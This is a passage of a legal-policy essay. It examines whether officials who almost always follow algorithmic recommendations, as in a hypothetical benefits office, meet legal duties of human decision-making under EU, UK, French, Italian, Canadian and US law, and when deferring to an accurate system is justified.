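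The office's obvious defence is that the officer, not the software, makes the decision. The German credit agency SCHUFA made a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

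The court held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the agency would not have to explain its method and the bank could not explain a method it did not know.

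The score therefore counted as a decision because of a factual finding, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out. A claimant who wants to rely on the ruling needs similar evidence. The German finding was about what happens after a bad score, so the comparable figure for the benefits officer is how often they follow a recommendation to stop paying. They follow 19 of the 20, or 95%. The officer agrees with 99.5% of all recommendations, but most of those are to keep paying.

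Even 95% agreement with the software does not prove that it caused the refusals, since an official may reach the same answer without seeing the recommendation, as the judge in Dane County often did. The EU court did not ask how many of the same loans a bank would have refused without a score. Its test is easier to meet than a test of causation. This helps claimants, but the test could also apply to an office where a careful officer agrees with the software because its recommendations are good.

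If an outside company calculates the benefit recommendations, *OQ v Land Hessen* probably applies to the company, which would need one of the exceptions. If the office runs its own software, the argument is weaker because the same body holds the method and makes the decision. The claimant would then have to argue that the officer had no real part in the decision. Guidelines that EU data protection regulators revised in 2018 support this argument because they require meaningful, not token, oversight. But neither the guidelines nor the ruling sets a minimum time for reviewing each file or a minimum rate at which officers must change recommendations.

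Even where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, it does not necessarily require an official to consider each case. The Court of Justice described the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, but a national law can still authorise fully automated decisions. That law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision.

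The prohibition may change. The European Commission has proposed moving away from it and making automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels. Early in 2026, a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, appeared to drop the proposed change to Article 22, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. The governments agreed their position on the wider reform on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to settle a final text with the European Parliament.

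### What the office must explain

When Article 22 applies, the GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The firm that produced the assessment sent her a score that instead suggested very good credit, and explained only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

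An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman who had been scored needed her data, the formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated in the same way over the surrounding year, so that she could check the firm's account.

The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of how the system worked and of its result in her case. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. She had to be able to understand which of her data the firm had used and how. The court suggested that, for a score like hers, it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

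This is the information Eric Loomis lacked when he challenged his COMPAS score. The ruling also deals with trade secrets better than the Wisconsin decision did. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the protected material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which normally refused access whenever it would reveal a business secret. They added that a firm is not excused from explaining a system because it is complex.

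In the benefits office, an explanation of this kind might read: "If your file had shown one change of address this year instead of three, the system would have recommended that we keep paying you." The claimant could then prove that two of the moves were someone else's. But the explanation does not say why moving house affects entitlement, as a statement of reasons would have to. If the officer played a meaningful part in the decision, the claimant may not be entitled even to this explanation, because the GDPR guarantees it only for solely automated decisions.

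The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with this last problem. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's published text of the Act, covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, even if an officer signs them. A person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone who does not know about the software is unlikely to ask, but if they did, an honest reply from the benefits office would have to mention that its officer nearly always follows the software.

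French law has required something similar for years. Under the code on relations between the public and the administration, a public body that bases a decision on an algorithm must disclose this in the decision, even if a person took part. The claimant can then ask how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, and for the data, settings and weights used in their case. The benefits office would therefore have to describe the officer's role, though it could probably do so in general terms ("an officer reviews every recommendation") without giving the relevant figures.

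### Which AI Act duties apply now

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but without the rules that define high-risk systems and set out the duties of their makers and users. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed those rules in July because technical standards were late and several countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists access to essential services, law enforcement and the administration of justice among the uses that the delay affects.

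| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | Since February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 |
| Explain decisions based on high-risk systems (Article 86) | Outside the postponed chapter, but depends on its definition of "high-risk" |
| Provide for human oversight of systems for benefits, policing or courts (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 |
| Bring public authorities' existing high-risk systems into line | 2 August 2030 |

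It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027. The legislators did not postpone the article itself, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and they postponed the rules for deciding which systems those are. A benefits office could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system until then.

An office that already has its software may have much longer to comply. The Act's rules on high-risk systems will apply to a system installed before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. On an ordinary reading, this transitional rule also covers Article 86. The officer could therefore go on approving 199 recommendations a day for nearly four more years before the Act required any change, although the GDPR and national law would apply throughout.

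The duty that already applies is modest. The Act originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff using AI understood it well enough. Organisations now need only help staff develop that understanding, and Future of Privacy Forum notes that they need not guarantee any particular level. A short training course on automation bias would probably satisfy this duty, even if the officer still had 144 seconds for each file.

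### How much a person must do

Britain has replaced Article 22 with rules that come closer to defining human involvement. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone deciding whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers may also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. These rules took effect on 5 February 2026.

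The Act adds little detail, so guidance matters. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, addressed a situation almost identical to the benefits officer's in AI guidance written under the earlier law. It warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. On that approach, the figure of 199 out of 200 would not decide the case by itself. The benefits office would need records of what the officer had read and why the officer agreed, and would probably lose without them.

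A ruling that the officer played no meaningful part in a decision would often change little for the office. The British Act no longer bans most solely automated decisions. It requires the office to tell claimants about them, let claimants make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. A claimant who wins therefore gains a right to ask for a person, but the Act does not specify how carefully that person must review the case. The office could pass the complaint to a colleague with the same daily target.

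Proof of the officer's review matters more if the decision relies on health data, as many disability benefit decisions do. A stricter ban still applies to such data, so whether the decision was lawful may depend on the quality of that review.

*Article 14* of the AI Act, in the Commission's text, requires a company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

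A supplier could meet much of this with a clear manual, a warning on the screen and an override button. The benefits officer might have all three and still change only one recommendation a day, because the office sets the target. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on suppliers, the Act does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A claimant could argue that 144 seconds a file is not adequate support, but the EU has postponed that duty.

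The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it, although national or EU law may waive this for policing, migration and border control. An inspector could establish within minutes whether a second person had signed, but the second check adds little if both people approve 199 matches out of 200.

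Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board issued in 2019, bases its requirements on a system's likely effects. It covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it, so it still applies to the benefits software when an officer signs the decision. The department answers a questionnaire that places the system in one of four levels, according to how serious, lasting and reversible its effects are likely to be. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but at the two higher levels people must intervene at specific points and a person must make the final decision. The department must also test the system, monitor its results and give people a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached a decision.

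A system that stops benefits could belong at the directive's second or third level. If the office can quickly restore the money, the system may belong at the second, and the office could remove the officer from the process. If claimants are likely to lose their homes before the money is restored, it probably belongs at the third, where the officer must make the final decision. The officer already does this formally, but the directive does not say how many cases a person can properly decide in a day. A department could therefore comply with the letter of the rule by keeping the officer's signature and the daily case target.

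The directive's monitoring duty may do more good than its rule about the final decision, because a department that studied its results would notice that only one recommendation in 200 changed. But the directive is an internal government policy, not a statute, and does not itself give claimants a right to sue. They would have to use it as evidence in an ordinary judicial review claim.

### What France and Italy forbid

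French senators challenged a 2018 data protection law that allowed agencies to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. They raised an objection close to fettering, arguing that officials would give up their power to assess individual situations. The Constitutional Council disagreed in decision 2018-765 DC. It reasoned that the agency would still assess each person's situation, but through an algorithm and under rules and criteria the agency had set in advance.

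That answer suits a tax calculation better than a decision about whether someone is dangerous. The Council upheld the law only because of its safeguards. The agency must tell the person that it used an algorithm. If explaining how the algorithm works would reveal a protected secret, the agency may not base a decision on the algorithm alone. An official who hears an internal appeal may not rely solely on the algorithm either. The system also may not use sensitive data, such as health records.

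The Council also required the agency to keep enough control of the system to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it had treated the person. It concluded that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency checking and approving the changes. This excludes some machine learning, but not a model that learns from past data and then stays fixed until the agency approves a new version.

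These limits apply only to decisions based on the algorithm alone. If the benefits office were in France, it could therefore use a secret model, or one that kept changing, and argue that the officer made the decision. A court could check whether the officer really did, but the rule still gives the office a reason to keep an officer who does very little. Without the officer, the office would have to follow stricter rules on secrecy and appeals, which might serve claimants better.

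Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, set similar limits without a statute on algorithms to interpret. In rulings of April and December 2019, it considered software that the education ministry had used to assign teachers to posts. Some teachers had been sent far from home, to places they had not chosen, and could not find out why. In April the court held that the rule inside the software was subject to the same principles as any other administrative rule. People had to be able to know and understand it, and judges had to be able to review it in full.

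In December the court added that a person must be able to check, confirm or reject the automated result, and that the system must not discriminate. It refused to protect the supplier's secrecy, reasoning that a company that sells such tools to public bodies accepts the transparency this requires. It also saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion.

The Italian test depends heavily on the word "able". The benefits officer is able to reject a recommendation and does so once a day. A court that looked only at the officer's powers would find the test satisfied, but one that considered the 144 seconds might not. The requirement that people can understand the rule helps the claimant more, because it applies however many files the officer reads.

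### Rules for judges

Several countries are stricter about courts. Under a French statute, no court decision that assesses a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of their personality. If a score like COMPAS evaluates personality in this sense, a French judge could not lawfully count it among the grounds for ruling out probation, as a Wisconsin judge may. The dispute over Loomis's sentence could still arise in France, because a judge who had read a score might say that it only confirmed the other evidence, and a court would then have to decide whether the sentence was "based" on it.

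Italy's 2025 law on AI reserves to judges every decision on interpreting the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. Spain's General Council of the Judiciary issued a similar instruction in January 2026, under which AI may support judges but must stay under their control and may not replace them. In India, the High Court of Kerala adopted a policy for its district courts in July 2025 that forbids judges to use AI to reach findings, grant relief or decide a case.

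Suppose the officer were a judge with 200 traffic fines to review, each with a recommended penalty. The Kerala policy would forbid this arrangement because the tool proposes the result. The Italian law would require the judge to make the assessment in each case, which is hard to do in 144 seconds a file unless the facts are simple and undisputed. But a judge who signs 199 of the recommended penalties can still claim to have decided each case, and because judges deliberate in secret, that claim is harder to test than the same claim from the benefits officer.

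Kerala's policy partly addresses this problem by requiring courts to keep a detailed record of every use of an AI tool, including how a person verified the output. A driver who appealed could use the record to show that a tool had been involved and to ask what the judge had checked. If the record said only "verified by the judge" 200 times in a day, that might be the driver's best evidence that the judge had not checked the output properly.

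## Whether a better adviser makes deference lawful

A rule that requires a human decision can do harm if the human makes more mistakes than the system. Most of the judges who overrode the bail algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city made its results worse, and telling them to think for themselves would not have helped the people they detained needlessly. "The system recommended it" may therefore be a better reason than it sounds. A department could defend an official who gave that reason as follows:

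1. Officials may adopt an expert's report.
2. They may do so because the expert is more likely than they are to be right.
3. Some systems are also more likely than the official to be right.
4. So an official may adopt the recommendation of such a system.
5. An official who departs from it will probably make the decision worse, and should have to justify doing so.

*Dover* supports the opening premise, since councillors may adopt their officers' report as their own reasons. There is also plenty of evidence that officials are fallible. Coglianese and Lai's *Assessing Automated Administration* describes errors and biases in public administration that come from both individual psychology and group decision-making. Williams notes that people act on hunches and that even a favourite football team's results can affect their judgment. Whether a particular system does better is a question of fact,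 and the risk tool in Dane County did no better.

In *The Problem of Authority*, the philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. He argues that people should follow an authority's directives if doing so helps them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than their own judgment would. The directive should reflect those reasons, and it then replaces them. If a system has already taken a claimant's earnings into account, an official who weighs the earnings again alongside its recommendation counts them twice.

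Raz wrote mainly about directives, such as laws, and a recommendation is not a directive. But *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) suggests that his account plausibly extends to authority over what to believe. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out how it would apply to a reliable system. On this view, someone who knows that the system outperforms them should adopt its answer outright, because mixing in their own opinion would make them less accurate.

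### One thousand claims

Suppose a benefits office must pay or refuse each of 1,000 claims, and investigators later establish the right answer to every one. The system was wrong in 50 cases, and the official, working alone, was wrong in 150. Both were wrong in 30.

| | Official right | Official wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 830 | 120 | 950 |
| System wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

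The official and the system disagreed in 140 cases. The system was right in 120 of them and the official in 20. An official who always followed the system would make 50 mistakes instead of 150. Overriding it only in those 20 cases would reduce the number to 30.

It is difficult for the official to identify those 20 cases. An official who overrode the system in 14 of the 140 disagreements at random would expect to correct two mistakes and make 12 new ones, bringing the total to 60 mistakes. An override helps only if the official is more likely than not to be right, but on average the official is right in one disagreement in seven. The official's confidence helps only if it is higher in the 20 cases than in the other 120.

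An official who has information the system lacks may still improve on the system's decisions. Suppose the system cannot read doctors' letters, and the official overrides it only when a letter contradicts the data the system used. The official does this 15 times and is right 12 times. The office then makes 41 mistakes, fewer than the official or the system would have made alone, even though the official deferred in 125 of the 140 disagreements.

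Lange defends a position close to this. An official would treat the system's output as a weighty reason and defer to it by default, but would withhold or reconsider deference if the question falls outside the area in which the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the official has reasons that the system's output plausibly does not reflect.

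The last exception is very close to the duty in *British Oxygen* to listen to anyone with something new to say. An official could therefore follow a good system nearly all the time without fettering their discretion. But they would first have to look for anything the system had missed, so its recommendation would never be their whole reason.

### Experts and thermometers

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the best-known legal case for relying on algorithms, Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that American agencies could lawfully use machine learning to guide decisions and sometimes to make them. In their view, a food safety official who uses a thermometer to work out how to store fish has not handed any power to the thermometer. An administrator who relies on subordinates also keeps the power to decide, because the administrator can override them. And an algorithm has no financial interests,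 unlike the private companies to which American courts have been reluctant to let Congress delegate power.

In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC*, a federal appeals court let the communications regulator use a private company's measurements of local radio markets in its rules on who could own stations. The court found no improper delegation because the regulator remained the sole judge of the public interest.

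These comparisons work better for a score than for a recommendation. A thermometer can show that the fish is at six degrees, but someone has to decide whether that is too warm. A system that recommends "refuse" has already applied a threshold for how much risk or doubt is acceptable, so it is like an instrument only if the benefits office set that threshold.

The comparison with an expert has a different weakness, because an official can question an expert. A doctor who learns that a patient has had a stroke since the examination may change the report. Such exchanges are one way for an official to find the 20 cases in which the system is wrong and the official is right.

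Coglianese and Lehr accept that algorithms are hard to cross-examine, since few claimants, lawyers or hearing officers have the statistical training to do it. They suggest that an agency could open its algorithm to challenge when adopting the rules for its use, and that claimants could look for errors in their own data on appeal.

Aziz Huq (2020) replies in *A Right to a Human Decision* that human decisions are about as opaque as algorithmic ones. Officials also often rely on experts whom nobody questions. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court let the government stop disability benefits after reviewing the paperwork, without a prior hearing. That weakens the contrast between expert advice and algorithmic scores but does not remove it, because a doctor's written report, unlike a bare score, normally gives reasons.

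Language models narrow the gap further because they can answer questions about their recommendations, though a fluent answer may not describe what produced the recommendation. An official would do better to ask something they can check, such as whether the system had received the doctor's letter of 3 July.

### What a system is accurate about

Investigators knew the right answers in the 1,000-case example, but a real office can test a system only against its records of past decisions. If the office had always wrongly refused people without bank statements, and few of them appealed, a system that repeated the mistake would look accurate.

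Coglianese and Lehr identify a similar problem in American case law. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court was reassured by a figure of 3.3% for decisions reversed on appeal, but such figures leave out people wrongly refused who never appealed. Judges have also disagreed about how much error is tolerable. One court called a rate of 18.96% "slight", while a dissenting judge in another case considered 11.67% a high risk. The official in the example is wrong 15% of the time, which falls between those two rates.

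A single error rate also treats every mistake as equally bad. Williams points out that the best measure depends on which errors are most serious, since a cancer test that misses tumours may do more harm than one that raises false alarms. Suppose the mistakes in the benefits office break down like this:

| | System | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 45 | 30 |
| Wrongly paid | 5 | 120 |
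| Total mistakes | 50 | 150 |

A wrongful payment costs the office money, but someone who is wrongly refused may lose their home. If the office considers a wrongful refusal eight times as bad as a wrongful payment, the system's mistakes add up to 365 and the official's to 360, so the official does slightly less harm despite making three times as many mistakes.

An agency can respond by building its preferred balance into the algorithm, as Coglianese and Lehr note. That is a good answer if the agency chose the balance deliberately. But no test of the software can show that eight is the right number, so someone with authority still has to choose and defend it.

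Many statutes also require more than a forecast. Huq rejects a general right to a human decision, but he thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical element, which he finds in many of the questions that courts now decide. He was writing about machine learning in 2020, and a current language model can readily generate arguments about whether an offender deserves another chance. But the department's argument depends on the model being more reliable than a judge, and nobody can show that for this question because there is no record of which offenders truly deserved another chance.

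Huq argues that mercy cannot support a right to a human decision because nobody is entitled to mercy. But a person can have a right to ask for something without a right to receive it. British Oxygen had no right to a grant, yet the ministry had to consider the company's arguments for one. If the law allows an official to be merciful and the system takes no account of mercy, the official must consider it separately.

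Sales wants to keep people in the process as "safety-valves" who can prevent unfair results in individual cases, especially in welfare and social housing. Solove and Matsumi similarly object in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023) that arguments based on human error leave out the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people.

Discretion may be necessary for mercy, but officials may show mercy more readily to some people than to others, which would be unfair. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom to depart from them. Huq reports that differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and that some studies also found wider racial disparities.

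### The person who holds the power

Being right more often does not give anyone the legal power to decide, even on a purely factual question. A retired judge might decide parole cases better than the current board, but the board could not let her decide them unless the law allowed it.

Raz's theory allows for this point, because it also requires that getting the answer right matter more than deciding for oneself. Most people, for example, would rather choose their own spouse than accept a matchmaker's choice, even if the matchmaker has a better record. An official has no comparable personal interest in deciding a benefit claim, but the public has an interest in the decision coming from someone it can hold to account. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues more broadly that Raz's test of better results does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

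Defenders of automation reply that it need not reduce accountability. Coglianese and Lehr point out that people set an algorithm's goals, may reject its results and can switch it off. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) suggests that responsible use of machine learning might serve both expertise and democratic accountability better than present practice does. This is plausible for a department as a whole, because a minister can explain and correct one system more easily than the habits of 1,000 caseworkers.

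McCann is more worried about the individual case, where front-line staff may leave responsibility to software whose designers never see its effects on the public. Although someone can then answer for the system, no one has judged that this claimant should go without money. If the statute requires an official to decide each claim, choosing excellent software does not fulfil that duty.

### Dignity and the right to a human decision

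Sales gives two arguments from dignity for keeping humans involved in decisions. First, people value being heard by another person who can acknowledge and empathise with their experience, even when they have no new information to offer. Second, predicting people's future from their past behaviour fails to treat them as moral agents who can break old habits.

Huq doubts that dignity favours human decision-makers. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating to have a stranger examine their failings for a few minutes and then judge them, and the stranger may simply dislike them. He mentions users of the therapy chatbot Woebot who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. He also suggests that the wish for human contact may fade as people grow used to machines. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* predicts that the public may in time call for decisions by AI.

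Huq's examples show that some people would prefer a machine, which is a good argument for offering them one. The examples do not help a prisoner who wants to address the board in person. If the board has already decided to follow the system whatever he says, his hearing is a pretence, and he has reason to feel insulted even if the result is right. The board can respect his dignity without ignoring the system, because it can listen to him properly and still conclude that the system's estimate is sound.

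The argument about moral agency is weaker against algorithms in particular, because a judge who reads a long criminal record also predicts the future from the past. But a human listener can offer a chance to explain what has changed. A prisoner can tell the board that he has stopped drinking, and the board can ask questions and believe him, while his score may stay the same for years. Even Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in a short summary of their article, urge governments to keep ways for officials to engage empathically with the public.

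Huq objects to a right to human review mainly because it may produce more mistakes. He takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She was cleared only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Most readers conclude that everyone should have access to such a person.

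Huq answers that people with bad cases would also ask for review, and reviewers could not reliably tell them from people like Taylor. Those with money or education might be more likely to ask. Reviewers would correct some mistakes and make others, and giving a house to the wrong applicant would deny it to a needier person. He prefers to audit and improve the system for everyone, and tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

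This is a strong argument about how a legislature should design a benefits scheme, but a weaker answer to someone in Taylor's position under an existing statute that entitles each applicant to a lawful decision. A low overall error rate does not make a particular refusal lawful if the official ignored evidence that the background check concerned someone else. Individual reviews can also reveal faults that an audit missed, and Huq accepts that they may be useful for this.

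Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity. He thinks the law should find other ways to foster human agency, rather than simply replace the right with better machines, because putting a person in the loop is no longer enough.

### Ignoring a system that works

Officials can presumably be wrong to ignore a system as well as to follow one. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city gave way to pressure from residents and went back to having people choose which pipes to check, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Suppose a resident whose pipe the tool would have found asked an English court to hold the decision to stop using it irrational.

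English courts do not appear to have decided such a case. Williams notes that they have sometimes reviewed a public body's choice of decision-making system, and she expects them to review choices between automated systems too. But the court would ask only whether the decision fell within the range of reasonable responses. A council that had seriously considered the tool could probably defend its decision on any one of several grounds, such as cost, privacy, the secrecy of the tool's method or the need to regain residents' trust.

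The resident would have a better chance if the council had refused even to look at the evidence. The claim would be strongest where the question was purely factual, independent tests on local cases showed far fewer mistakes, and the council gave no reason for its refusal. A statute like the one in *Ewert* would also help, because a prison service that must take all reasonable steps to use accurate information may have to consider a better tool as well as test a doubtful one.

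American claimants might have another argument. Under *Mathews*, a court deciding what procedure is due considers the person's interest, the government's interest, the risk of error and the probable value of additional safeguards. Agencies usually cite the government's interest to avoid giving people a hearing. A claimant could use the same test to argue that a cheap, proven system is itself a valuable safeguard. Coglianese and Lehr make the weaker claim that no agency should categorically rule out using algorithms to support its decisions in individual cases.

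Even if a claimant succeeds, the court should not order the official to follow the system. The official's error would be refusing to consider useful evidence, so the remedy would be to require the official to consider it. The official could still disagree with the system after doing so, if there were a good reason.

### When only departures need a defence

The department ended its argument by demanding that officials justify departing from a good system. In the benefits office this seems sensible, because the official is wrong in six out of seven disagreements. But if the official never has to justify agreeing, nobody looks at the 860 cases in which the official and the system agreed. Those cases include 30 mistakes, more than the official could correct by overriding the system perfectly when they disagree.

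The rule also makes independent judgment take more time than deference. If each written justification takes 20 minutes, an official who followed their own view in all 140 disagreements would spend almost 47 hours writing justifications, while an official who always agreed would spend none. After a few months, a busy official might stop forming a view before looking at the recommendation. There would then be few disagreements, and the 20 cases in which the official would have been right would go unnoticed.

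The official would still have the legal power to say no, but in practice could only apply for exceptions. The system would decide every case in which nobody applied for one.

An office can ask for good reasons for departures from the recommendation without creating this imbalance. It could require the official to explain every refusal to the claimant, whichever answer the system gave, which is the approach Lord Mustill took in *Doody*. It could also have someone who has not seen the recommendation decide afresh a random sample of the cases where the official and the system agreed, which nobody checks at present. A sample of 100 would contain three or four of their shared mistakes on average, though the second person might miss some of them.
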